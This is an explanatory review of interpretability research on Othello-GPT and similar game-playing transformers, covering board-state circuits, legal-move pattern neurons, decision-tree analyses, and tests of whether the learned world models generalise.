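This pattern fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The probe was trained on activations from layer 6, and Lin and colleagues note that separate probes for each layer might have given somewhat different results. A fixed probe can show a rise and fall because the network stores the same information in a slightly different direction at another layer. Many orderly procedures also produce provisional answers. For example, a program that first assumed no disc had flipped, and then corrected that board in several passes, could produce much the same probe results.

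The traced neuron is the stronger evidence, but it is the only fully worked example. Lin and colleagues conjectured that the network works out the whole board in the same way. Two of the four, Karvonen and Rager, later joined Singh and colleagues in a more systematic search, which fitted small decision trees to the network's neurons. The trees took the current board, the latest move and the discs it flipped as inputs, so they could have expressed a rule like L1N421's in three steps. Most of the neurons the trees described well were in layers 5 and 6, after the network has largely worked out the board. Singh and colleagues conclude that layers 0 to 4 seem to build the board in a more distributed way.

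That counts somewhat against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which most early neurons follow crisp local rules, but not against a looser version. An early neuron might respond to the order in which players filled certain squares, and the trees' inputs included no information about order beyond the latest move. Singh and colleagues did find some neurons that fire almost exclusively when the disc on G2 has just flipped. Two of the four best matches also mark G2 as the opponent's.

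### Carrying earlier colours forward

L1N421 works from the move list. A network could also do less computation by reusing the partial board states it computed for earlier moves. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, argues that the attention layers do this through what he calls the Previous Color Circuit.

Most heads in Othello-GPT attend to only one player's earlier moves. Maar found that they give less weight to distant moves and that their attention patterns hardly change from game to game. He proposed that these heads copy each disc's owner from the earlier positions. A head can copy "mine" and "yours" unchanged from an even number of moves back, because the same player is about to move, but has to swap them when it looks back an odd number.

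Maar found that the direction marking a disc as just flipped, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered, has the largest effect on the colour that the attention heads write. The heads therefore write something like a weighted average of the disc's recent owners, in which the move that last flipped it counts most. If they copied from all recent positions equally, they would mix the disc's current owner with its earlier ones.

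In his example, the network has processed position 19 of a game as far as layer 1, and the provisional board wrongly shows the disc on D3 as "yours". The board at position 18 has the same mistake. But a flip at position 16 gave the disc to the player who moved then, and layer 0 recorded that flip. The attention heads in layer 1 give position 16 the most weight and change D3 to "mine", which is correct because position 16 is an odd number of moves back. The MLP then works from this corrected board and correctly marks D3 as flipped by the latest move.

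To measure how much of the heads' behaviour this circuit explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to four directions ("flipped", "mine", "yours" and the stream's average) and passed it through the attention layers. He then compared the owners they wrote with those they wrote from the full stream. Over 64,000 games, the two agreed on 81.8 per cent of occupied squares, where chance would give 50 per cent. Using the "flipped" direction alone gave 76.8 per cent. With all four directions, agreement reached 97 per cent for some combinations of layer, stage of the game and region of the board. Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated, which seems fair.

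Other work suggests that the network depends heavily on information stored at earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward computation at one position for helping later predictions. The myopic network trained less stably, never matched the ordinary one, and represented the board much worse. The restriction should have mattered less if the network could compute the board just as well at each position from the raw move list.

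Maar's second experiment directly tested whether the model uses rules to flip discs. He had found neurons that seemed to follow clear flip rules. For example, L1N1411 seemed to respond when a disc placed on H7, G6 or F5 trapped a diagonal run ending at C2 (Maar numbers the columns from 0 to 7). He therefore defined a family of exact rules, each specifying the friendly disc at the end of a run, the direction and the number of discs to flip. Over 10,000 games, he assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

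For each test position, he then kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set all the others to their averages. If the rule neurons do the flipping, the probe's readings of which discs had flipped should have changed from layer to layer much as they do in the intact network, but they didn't. The reduced network did no better than one with every MLP neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons belonged to some rule that the experiment left much of the layer intact.

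Maar describes this as "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and it should not count for more than that. He tested one family of rules, checked his code thoroughly on only one example, and says a bug is possible. The test also suits exact rules better than rules that are sometimes wrong. L1N421 does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so its rule was outside the family he tested. And if a flip depends on small contributions from many neurons, keeping only the best matches would remove much of what the network uses.

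His copying circuit is the more informative result. Singh and colleagues treat it as explicitly not rule-based, because it carries ownership forward for the whole board. It can coexist with local rules, which would then only have to correct an estimate of the board that is already mostly right. But "many independent rules" is an incomplete description, since the rules at one move depend on estimates made at earlier moves.

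### Why the network cannot replay the game

One commenter on Lin and colleagues' findings doubted that a transformer of this size and shape could run a more algorithmic solution. If it can't, finding heuristics in it is little evidence of whether a network capable of both would learn heuristics rather than an algorithm.

The obvious algorithm replays the game one move at a time. The following game continues the worked example for three more moves.

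| Move | Disc placed | Discs flipped | Earlier flips this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black, C5 | D5 to black | None |
| 2 | White, C6 | D5 to white | Move 1 made D5 black |
| 3 | Black, D6 | D5 to black | Move 2 made D5 white |
| 4 | White, C4 | C5 and D4 to white | None |
| 5 | Black, B3 | C4 to black | Move 3 made D5 black |

Black's disc on B3 traps C4 only because D5 is black. If D5 were white, Black would trap nothing, because the next square on the diagonal, E6, is empty. Move 3 flipped D5 to black, which was possible only because of move 2, and move 2 depended on move 1. Anyone who replays the game has to work out these flips in sequence before knowing who owns C4.

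A person does this by keeping the finished board in mind and updating it. Othello-GPT has no equivalent, because each layer at one position can read only what the layers below it wrote at earlier positions. Suppose the network needs $L_t$ layers to finish the board after move $t$, and that it always starts from the finished board for the move before. It can read that board only in the next layer up, so

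$$L_t \geq L_{t-1} + 1, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad L_t \geq t.$$

If Othello-GPT updated the board one move per layer, its eight layers would cover only eight moves. The lower layers at one position can't use a board completed in higher layers at the previous position. Adding a predicted move to the list doesn't help, because the list contains only moves.

The commenter concluded that a network like this cannot have a self-contained module that works out every flip, because the module would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. Whatever the network takes from earlier positions must therefore be only partly worked out, which in Othello-GPT seems to mean estimates that are probably right. Maar's circuit fits this description well, since its heads copy provisional boards from the layer below.

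Local rules avoid the problem. For example, a rule in the style of L1N421 might be that if a player has just filled B3 and C4 is occupied, then C4 belongs to that player. This rule gives the right answer in the game above without tracking D5's three colour changes, but it would be wrong in other games.

If depth is the constraint, the board should be harder to compute late in the game. Maar found that at every layer the probe is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after that. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. Both results fit the depth argument, but late positions differ from early ones in other ways, such as having far more discs.

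### Compact procedures that would fit

The depth argument rules out replaying the game one move at a time, but it doesn't rule out every compact algorithm. In the five-move game, for example, move 4 flips D4 regardless of what happened to D5, so the network could work out that flip while still processing moves 1 to 3. The number of layers needed depends on the longest chain of dependent flips, which can be shorter than the game. A typical 60-move game may still contain chains longer than eight flips, but neither side of the discussion measured them.

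*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives a more general, theoretical reply. It covers systems that move from state to state as they read a sequence, such as a board updated by moves. A transformer can simulate $T$ steps with $T$ layers, but it can also use divide and conquer. Each move is a function that turns one board into another. The network can combine moves 1 and 2 into one function while it combines moves 3 and 4 into another, then combine those results, and so on. This takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, or six for 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

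But combining two moves in this way when the board is unknown requires the network to represent their effect on every possible board. The general construction needs a width that grows with the number of possible states, and 64 squares with three states each allow up to $3^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$. Othello-GPT's residual stream has a width of only 512. Even if the moves were split into chunks, with about eight layers each processing about eight moves, the required width would be in the tens of trillions without exploiting any structure in the game.

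So depth alone does not rule out a compact algorithm, but the known general shortcuts are far too wide for this network. A shortcut that exploited the structure of Othello might be small enough, but nobody in the discussion produced one. The commenter considered finishing one half of the board before the other, but thought this would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one region. Another participant, who had also tried to design the best algorithm for this architecture, thought Othello-GPT might already be fairly close to it.

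Experiments with other networks also suggest that much of the computation happens in parallel. In the 6×6 model, replaying the game would take 31 layers, yet the ownership probe stops improving after about five. Linear probes in the same study could also read the previous board and the discs just captured. A replay would need both, but this is limited evidence for replay because the previous board can be worked out from the current board and the latest captures. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dean Hazineh and colleagues that found a linear board representation even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although deeper models had stronger ones. One layer can't replay a game, so a rough version of the board must be available with almost no serial computation.

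### When a list of rules is an algorithm

Another objection is that the network's many local rules could themselves count as an algorithm. One commenter gave the example of an ordinary program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops. Anyone watching the processor would see a long series of local checks, and only their order would reveal the algorithm. On parallel hardware, the checks would all run at once, so even that order would disappear.

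A circuit has a fixed size, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, which could in principle have nothing in common. Circuit theorists call the family uniform if one program can generate all its members. By analogy, if a short description generates Othello-GPT's entire list of rules, the list is a compact algorithm in parallel form. Such a description might be that, for every square, direction and length of run, a player who has just filled the square gets the run next to it if that run is occupied.

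This is the best reply to the hypothesis, because it shows that finding many small rules does not settle whether the computation is compact. Regularity across the rules would be evidence that it is. The little evidence available is against this, since L1N421's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board. But shifting the rule sideways is a harsh test. A column that misses the centre has no square that is always occupied, so the most useful rule there may be different. Othello's starting position looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a fairer test would be whether the network has a matching rule that runs up from the bottom edge.

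Even if the list were perfectly regular, the network would differ from the program, which stores its rule once. Each local version of the rule in the network has its own weights, and nothing in the architecture forces two versions to agree, so training could get one right and the other slightly wrong. Another commenter doubted that the repetition is wasteful, since a network that used a general pattern would still have to apply it separately at every place on the board within a single pass.

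### Size and the experiments proposed

Lin and colleagues worried that their network was too large for its task to be a good stand-in for language models. Networks of the same size can learn chess, which has a much larger game tree. With 25 million parameters for Othello alone, the network may have had room to memorise thousands of heuristics and no pressure to find a simpler solution. They suggested training models of different sizes, because smaller ones might have to share components between squares or learn a real algorithm. The 6×6 model is not a test of this, because its game is smaller as well as its network.

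Commenters also proposed changing the network's shape and training. One suggested training a narrow, deep network on a small but very varied set of games to see whether it would "grok", which means switching from memorised patterns to a general solution after long training. Depth matters here because a network with 60 layers could replay the game, though it might not learn to. Another commenter wanted to see whether the rules in a much larger network would depend more on one another.

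Another proposed experiment would give a network the board as an 8×8 image, with one patch per square, to see whether it learned a single rule that works everywhere. One commenter predicted that it would learn an exact algorithm, because an image of the board removes the need for a long series of updates. The commenter also described a harder version, in which the network gets a video of the moves that shows where each disc was placed but never which discs flipped. The network would then see the board's geometry but still have to work out who owned each square, so the experiment would separate the effect of not knowing the layout from the effect of having too few layers.

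## How Othello-GPT decides which moves are legal

Once Othello-GPT has an estimate of the board, it no longer needs the history of the game to find the legal moves. The depth argument therefore doesn't apply to this step, and the network can check every square at the same time. Cao and colleagues distinguish three rules: use an empty square, flank a disc, and move in turn. The third needs no separate check because the labels "mine" and "yours" are relative to the player to move. If a square is legal only for the opponent, the labels along its lines are the wrong way round, so a check for flanking rejects it.

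### Counting the patterns

A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken run of opposing discs leads from it to one of the player's own discs.

A program can apply that rule anywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT may need a separate check for each line that could make a move legal. Lin and colleagues call such a line a board pattern and count 1,036 of them.

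The total is easy to reproduce. A pattern with $n$ opposing discs occupies $n + 2$ squares, counting the empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. It fits into a row of eight squares in $7 - n$ places, and $n$ can be anything from 1 to 6. There are 16 rows and columns, and each line works in two directions, so the number of straight patterns is

$$16 \times 2 \times (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 672.$$

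A diagonal pattern can slide both sideways and up or down, which gives $(7 - n)^2$ places for each of the four diagonal directions:

$$4 \times (36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 364.$$

Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 never occur because they start from one of the four centre squares (19 each), which are never empty. The other 960 are spread quite evenly over the 60 playable squares, from 15 for each square one step in from the edge to 18 for each corner.

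Only a few patterns are present at any moment. After C5 and C6 in the worked example, Black has four legal moves, and each depends on a single pattern. For instance, C7 is legal because C6 is white and C5 is black. A network with one detector for each pattern would have four active detectors here. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each of its eight layers, easily enough for one detector per pattern.

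### The first pattern neuron

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding a neuron of this kind in 2023. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that changed only the last move, from H1 to G1. (Nanda numbers the columns from 0, so his labels are one lower.) The change made C1 illegal as the next move. He then ran the model on the second version with individual neurons set to their values from the first. Setting one neuron, L5N1393, restored 75 per cent of the difference in C1's logit.

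The neuron was most active when D2 belonged to the opponent and E3 to the player about to move, and its input weights also favoured an empty C1. Together, these conditions form the shortest diagonal pattern that makes C1 a legal move. In terms of black and white, the neuron responded to one pair of colours on odd-numbered moves and the opposite pair on even ones, which helped give Nanda the idea of relative labels.

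Because a neuron responds to a weighted sum, it can check several squares together and even detect two patterns at once. The example below uses the diagonal C1, D2, E3, F4. Its scores are invented, but a neuron could compute them from the network's linear board representation.

| Square | Score |
|---|---|
| C1 | 0 if empty, otherwise −4 |
| D2 | 0 if yours, otherwise −4 |
| E3 | 2 if mine, 0 if yours, −2 if empty |
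| F4 | 2 if mine, otherwise 0 |

If the neuron fires at a total of 2 or more, it fires exactly when one or two trapped discs on this diagonal make C1 legal.

L5N1393 does not fully fit this description. Nanda found the diagonal in almost every position where the neuron was highly active, but the neuron's activation was negative in many other positions with the diagonal. Some further condition must apply, which he did not identify. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D2, which makes no sense if it fires only when D2 is occupied.

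When Nanda reversed the experiment and replaced single neurons in the first version with their values from the second, he found none that the prediction depended on. He suspects the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network's activity at each step. A network trained this way develops backups instead of relying on any one component, and these backups complicate every ablation of Othello-GPT.

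### Hundreds more

Lin and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically. They treated each neuron as a classifier that gives a positive result whenever its activation passes a threshold, and compared these results with the patterns on 60,000 boards. If $P$ is the share of positive results that are correct (precision) and $R$ is the share of real cases that the neuron catches (recall), the F1 score is

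$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A score above 0.99 requires both shares to be at least 98 per cent. The researchers found 610 neurons that scored this high for some group of patterns, counting a positive result as correct if any pattern in the group was present. They accepted a group only if all its patterns made the same move legal. Otherwise, a neuron active in every position would have passed as a perfect detector of all the patterns together.

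The neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 that met this standard covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and dropped the condition about a single move, coverage rose to 90.6 per cent. If both figures are shares of the full 1,036 patterns, they understate coverage, because 76 of those patterns never occur and no neuron can detect them. As shares of the 960 patterns that can occur, the figures would be about 81 and 98 per cent.

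Some of this coverage may be overstated. Long runs of trapped discs are less common than short ones, and a rare pattern has little effect on its group's score, so a neuron could miss such a pattern quite often and still pass.

The rules for legal moves differ in kind from the ones that build the board. L1N421, a neuron that helps build the board, predicts who owns three squares and is wrong in about one case in six. A legal-move neuron detects a board pattern that guarantees a move is legal, so it is never wrong about the move if it detects the pattern correctly and the network has the board right. The network's treatment of legal moves looks much like Othello's one-sentence rule for them, written out case by case.

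Lin and colleagues also removed pattern neurons to test whether the network used them. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron in positions that contained one of its patterns lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03 per cent. The effect is specific to the matching square but very small, as one would expect if several neurons share each function.

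### The brake in the last layer

In the same experiment on layer 7, the last layer, removing a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent. These neurons detect that a move is legal and then lower its score.

Lin and colleagues suggest that this follows from training on random games, where the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. The earlier pattern neurons would tend to give a move that is legal along three lines a higher score than a move that is legal along only one, because three sets of detectors raise its score instead of one. A neuron in the last layer that lowers the highest scores the most would even them out.

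Nanda had guessed at a different purpose, compensating for dropout. In both versions of his game, a single layer 7 neuron strongly lowered C1's score. When he restored L5N1393 alone, this effect weakened, and the change in layer 7 added to the recovery of C1's score. A neuron that suppresses a move less when the upstream signal is weaker than usual would keep the output steady when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

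The two explanations are compatible, since suppression that responds to the strength of the signal would help with both problems. Training a version of Othello-GPT without dropout could help to distinguish between them. If its last layer still suppressed legal moves, the better explanation would be that the layer equalises the probabilities.

### Rough guesses along the way

Some neurons in this part of the network don't implement exact rules. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons", such as neuron 18 in layer 0, which respond mainly to the number of moves played and hardly at all to which moves they were. These neurons appear to get their information from the position signal that the network adds to each token.

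The move number is useful because some squares are more likely to be legal at certain stages of the game. Nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, and edge and corner squares become more likely to be legal later, until the board is nearly full. Lin and colleagues think the clock neurons raise and lower the scores of squares to match these changes, but they did not establish how the network uses these neurons.

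The logit lens shows a second rough heuristic. The scores of legal moves rise gradually from layer to layer while those of illegal moves fall, but illegal squares next to a disc tend to score higher than other illegal squares. Adjacency is a sensible first filter because a legal move always has a neighbouring disc, but many illegal squares pass it too. After the opening moves C5 and C6, for example, B5 touches both discs, yet Black cannot play there.

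The lens also shows that the network starts computing legal moves before it has finished computing the board state. It determines the legal moves mostly in the last two layers, but its very early layers already contain some information about them. This early signal could come from the rough guesses alone, since the move number and the list of filled squares are available almost immediately.

### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

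Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that matched patterns they had defined in advance, whereas Singh and colleagues used an algorithm to find each neuron's rule. For each MLP neuron, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of the neuron's activation. The questions could draw on 320 facts about the board and the latest move. They used 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions before each prediction.

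Four questions are enough for the neuron sketched above. The tree first asks whether C1 is empty, then whether D2 is yours, then whether E3 is yours. If E3 is yours, the last question is whether F4 is mine. If it isn't, the last question is whether E3 itself is mine. Two paths lead to a high activation:

- C1 is empty and D2 is yours and E3 is mine
- C1 is empty and D2 is yours and E3 is yours and F4 is mine

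The neuron's rule is satisfied when either path applies, a form logicians call an OR of ANDs, or disjunctive normal form. To extract such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues divided the end points of each tree into high and low activations, kept the paths to the high ones and simplified the wording. Their software can also list the neurons whose rules match a given pattern.

They scored each tree by how much of the variation in the neuron's activation it explained. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation in position $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the tree's prediction and $\bar{a}$ the neuron's average, then

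$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}.$$

A perfect tree scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 per cent) had a tree that scored above 0.7.

Two simpler methods did worse than the trees. One predicted each activation as a weighted sum of a few facts, so it could not express that D2 matters only when C1 is empty. The other was RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns lists of rules. Singh and colleagues also compared each neuron's input weights with the probe directions to work out which squares it reads, and the trees picked out more of those squares than the other methods did.

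The researchers also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board that such neurons might read instead. They erased the probe's directions from the activations at the end of layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original. The network therefore appears to have only one linear representation of the board at that depth, although this test could not detect a nonlinear one.

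### Swapping neurons for their trees

A tree can predict a neuron's activation without capturing the part that matters to the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced every neuron that scored above 0.7 with the output of its tree, first in a growing number of early layers and then in a growing number of late ones. They left out layer 7, which they thought mainly cleaned up the output. The network's predictions of legal moves stayed accurate, and its probabilities changed little. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their averages instead sharply reduced performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

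The comparison shows that these neurons carry information the network needs and that short rules preserve most of it. It does not show that short rules could replace a whole layer, because more than half of the neurons in layer 5 were left unchanged. The trees also took the true board as input, so in layers 0 to 4, where the network is still computing the board state, a replaced neuron received better information than the original had. This matters much less in layers 5 and 6, where the network's own representation of the board is almost always right. Trees that took probe readings as input instead fitted the neurons about as well.

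### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The most specific test is the ablation described earlier, which used a second pattern for the same square as a control. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns with one trapped disc each, one a diagonal pointing towards the middle of the board and the other a row or column. Both were equally far from the centre, to avoid placing one in a busier area than the other. The researchers randomly made one pattern the target and the other the control, then used their software to list the neurons whose rules matched the target. They collected the positions from 500 games that contained exactly one of the two patterns, and set the listed neurons to zero in all of these positions.

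The results below are for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block.

| Effect on the move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below 1% of its former probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% of cases | 4.0% of cases |
| Falls below 10% | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |

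On every measure, removing the neurons impaired the model more on the pattern they were supposed to detect than on other patterns. The rules therefore describe something the neurons do, not just a correlation between their activity and the state of the board.

The neurons look more selective on some measures than on others. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger for the target, which fits the first two rows of the table. The ratio is only about four in the third row, and it is two for the average fall in probability. A fall of 0.68 in the logit roughly halves the odds of a move, so the neurons evidently matter in the control positions too. Some probably detect several patterns for the same square, as the neuron sketched above does.

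The results were weaker for the 12 playable squares around the centre. With those squares included, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its former value in 5.8 per cent of target cases and 1.5 per cent of control cases. Singh and colleagues think the model shares more machinery among these squares.

Even outside the centre, the network's list of legal moves hardly changed. Singh and colleagues counted the output for a position with $K$ legal moves as accurate if the top $K$ predictions were all legal. By this measure, accuracy in the target positions fell only from 99.995 to 99.8 per cent.

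That figure makes the network look more robust than it is. In one of the researchers' examples, the logit of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which cuts its odds by about 99 per cent. But illegal moves scored around 2.19, so the legal move still ranked above them and the output counted as accurate. The researchers therefore preferred to measure how far the probability fell.

So many moves may have survived because the network has backups, an obvious possibility given the use of dropout. The software may also have missed neurons that detect the target pattern but that no decision tree describes accurately. Some moves should have survived anyway, because the selection of positions, as Singh and colleagues describe it, excluded the control pattern but not the dozen or more other patterns for the same square. If one of those also made the move legal, a network that followed the rules perfectly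 would still predict it. Repeating the test only in positions where the target was the sole reason for the move would show how much of the gap this explains.

### The neurons without a short rule

No tree scored above 0.7 for the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of these neurons take part in more distributed computation, which would mean that the network combines clear rules with computation that is harder to describe.

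But part of the shortfall must come from the method. A pattern with three trapped discs has five conditions: an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a tree limited to four questions cannot test all five on one path. Of the 960 possible patterns, 428 have three or more trapped discs. Those patterns are less common in play, so a tree that omits them can still do well. But a neuron that mainly detects long runs would look less rule-like than it is. The 610 neurons in the earlier search had no such limit on pattern length.

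The analysis also assumes that the single neuron is the right unit to study. If the network spreads one rule across five neurons, each may look like noise when fitted separately. Some evidence from language models supports studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. But a tree fitted to one neuron at a time would not show how the 100 or so neurons in such a circuit work together.

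The step from board to moves is the part of Othello-GPT that comes closest to a known algorithm. Its rules are nearly exact and cover most of the patterns generated by Othello's one-sentence rule for legal moves. But the network seems to store them as separate cases, with rough approximations mixed in and a correction at the end. Singh and colleagues' weaker results near the centre also suggest that it doesn't handle every square in the same way. A direct test would be to check whether the detectors for different squares have weights that are shifted or rotated copies of one another.

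## Whether the learned rules hold in unfamiliar games

A network that stores the rules of a game as hundreds of separate cases may have gaps in situations that its training games rarely reached. Testing it on similar games would miss most of those gaps, because such games rarely reach those situations either. A high score on such a test may not even show that the network keeps track of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full, until no space is left. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions.

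Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has learned a game's rules completely if its predicted moves are exactly the legal ones after every possible sequence of moves. But a network whose predictions are nearly perfect may still be far from having learned the rules. Tests that compare its responses to different histories, or that divert a game from its usual course, are more revealing.

### Two routes to the same board

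In Othello, the openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 lead to the same board. White moves next, and the legal moves are C4 and E6. A network that works only from the board should respond to both openings in the same way. A network that relies on which moves tend to follow others might respond differently, especially if one order is much more common in its training games.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating two different boards as the same, and checking only its next move can miss this. Black's openings C5 and D6 lead to different boards, but White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 after either one. After White replies C6, Black can play C7 if the game opened with C5 but not if it opened with D6.

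Vafa and colleagues turned both ideas into scores. Take two histories, and let $A$ be the set of continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Let $A_m$ be the set that the network accepts after the first but not the second. In their main experiments, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. Let $T$ and $N$ contain the continuations in $A$ and $A_m$ that diverge only at their last move, such as "C6, C7" in the example. Then

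$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap A_m|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|N \cap A|}{|N|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network finds, and precision is the share of the differences it finds that are real. When both histories lead to the same board, no real differences exist, so precision is 0 if the network finds any and 1 if it finds none. The average precision over many such pairs is the compression score, the proportion of pairs that the network treats alike.

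The researchers first tried these scores on networks trained on routes through Manhattan. One network, trained on random walks, chose a valid turn almost every time, and a probe could read the driver's current location from it with 99 per cent accuracy. But it scored only 0.50 for compression. When two routes had reached the same place and had the same destination, its predictions of where the driver could go next differed about half the time.

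They then tested two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The two had performed similarly on standard tests of legal moves and on board probes. On the new scores, the random-game network did well at both grouping and distinguishing boards, while the championship network did badly at both. The championship network treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different ones.

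The 1 per cent threshold may make the championship network look worse than it is. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them will give many legal moves low probabilities. If a poor move gets 1.1 per cent after one opening and 0.9 per cent after the other, the network fails the test over a trivial difference.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. While each network generated a game, the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The random-game network still produced nearly perfect games no matter how many moves they replaced, but the championship network failed immediately.

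The championship network evidently depends on games following a familiar course. The random-game network's success is less informative, because a random game with some moves replaced by other legal moves is still much like the games it trained on. Better evidence that this network's rules carry over comes from the earlier experiment, in which a copy trained without any games that open with C5 played such games almost perfectly. The amount of training may also matter, since a program can generate unlimited random games, while the supply of championship games is fixed.

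### What Othello networks carry over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a trained network learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small set of labelled games. They then recorded the labels it predicted for other games, and repeated the process with many sets of random labels.

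The test measures which games get the same label, not how accurate the predictions are, because random labels have no pattern. If the network generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board should always get the same label, and games that reach different boards should not consistently match. Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't depend on whether the network represents discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

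The Othello networks had only a weak tendency to generalise from the board. They generalised more from the set of legal next moves, so they tended to give the same label to boards with the same legal moves, such as the positions after C5 and after D6.

This result is compatible with the editing experiments, in which changing the represented board changed the predicted moves. Those experiments show what Othello-GPT uses for its original task, while the labels show what a network most readily reuses for another. Othello-GPT's last layers convert the board into legal moves, and further training may pick up the information that is most prominent there. The network can therefore represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it for everything it learns later. This is still a limitation in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with a stronger tendency to generalise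 from the underlying state did better when trained on new tasks that depended on it.

### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules

Even for a single network playing ordinary games, different measures of rule-breaking give very different numbers. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01 per cent covers only the network's top choice in each position. Cao and colleagues had the random-game network play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from the network's probabilities. By move 59, 11.5 per cent of the games contained an illegal move.

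The 7.1 per cent probability of an illegal move that they report for move 58 is harder to interpret. Their main text presents it as the probability for the next move alone, but their appendix defines the curve as cumulative. If $p_k$ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at step $k$, the appendix's formula for each game is

$$P_t = 1 - \prod_{k \leq t} (1 - p_k).$$

On this definition, 7.1 per cent is the chance of at least one illegal move up to that point, and the average chance per move is only about 0.13 per cent. A cumulative curve would rise even if every move had the same risk, so the rise is weak evidence that late boards are harder for the network to compute.

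The figures of 7.1 and 11.5 per cent cannot be compared with 0.01 per cent, because they cover whole games and count all the probability the network gives to illegal moves, even when it is spread thinly. Suppose ten moves are legal and the network gives each of them 9.5 per cent, leaving 0.1 per cent for each of the other 50 squares. Its top choice is legal, but a move drawn from its probabilities will be illegal one time in 20.

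Cao and colleagues also replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe on the residual stream in the network's sixth layer could tell legal moves from illegal ones with 89 per cent accuracy.

They then built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations $z_t$ travel from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert.$$

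After an illegal move, this step tends to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. Given one legal and one illegal move, a score based on step length ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was about 76 per cent for discs that trapped nothing and 60 per cent for discs placed on occupied squares. Using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised the overall figure to 75 per cent.

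Discs that trap nothing may be easier to detect because they flip nothing and so change the board less than usual. The detector is still far from practical, since it wrongly flagged 37 per cent of legal moves at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

### Chess networks that read lists of moves

Networks can also learn chess from lists of moves, and chess games are longer and more varied than Othello games. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, one of the researchers behind the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, trained a language model on written records of chess games. He reported that linear probes could read both the board and an estimate of the players' skill from the model's activations. Estimating skill helps a network predict human moves because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position.

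Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tried to make networks of this kind choose illegal moves. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move in reply to such a sequence shows that it isn't sound. To find one, their program played White and always moved legally, while the network replied as Black with its most probable move. Unlike the compression score, this method needs no threshold for which moves the network accepts.

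The program chose White's moves in one of five ways. The most aggressive attack looked one move ahead and picked the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. Another was designed to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible, and a third always played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in one version of the detour experiments. The other two, included for comparison, chose legal moves at random or played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability.

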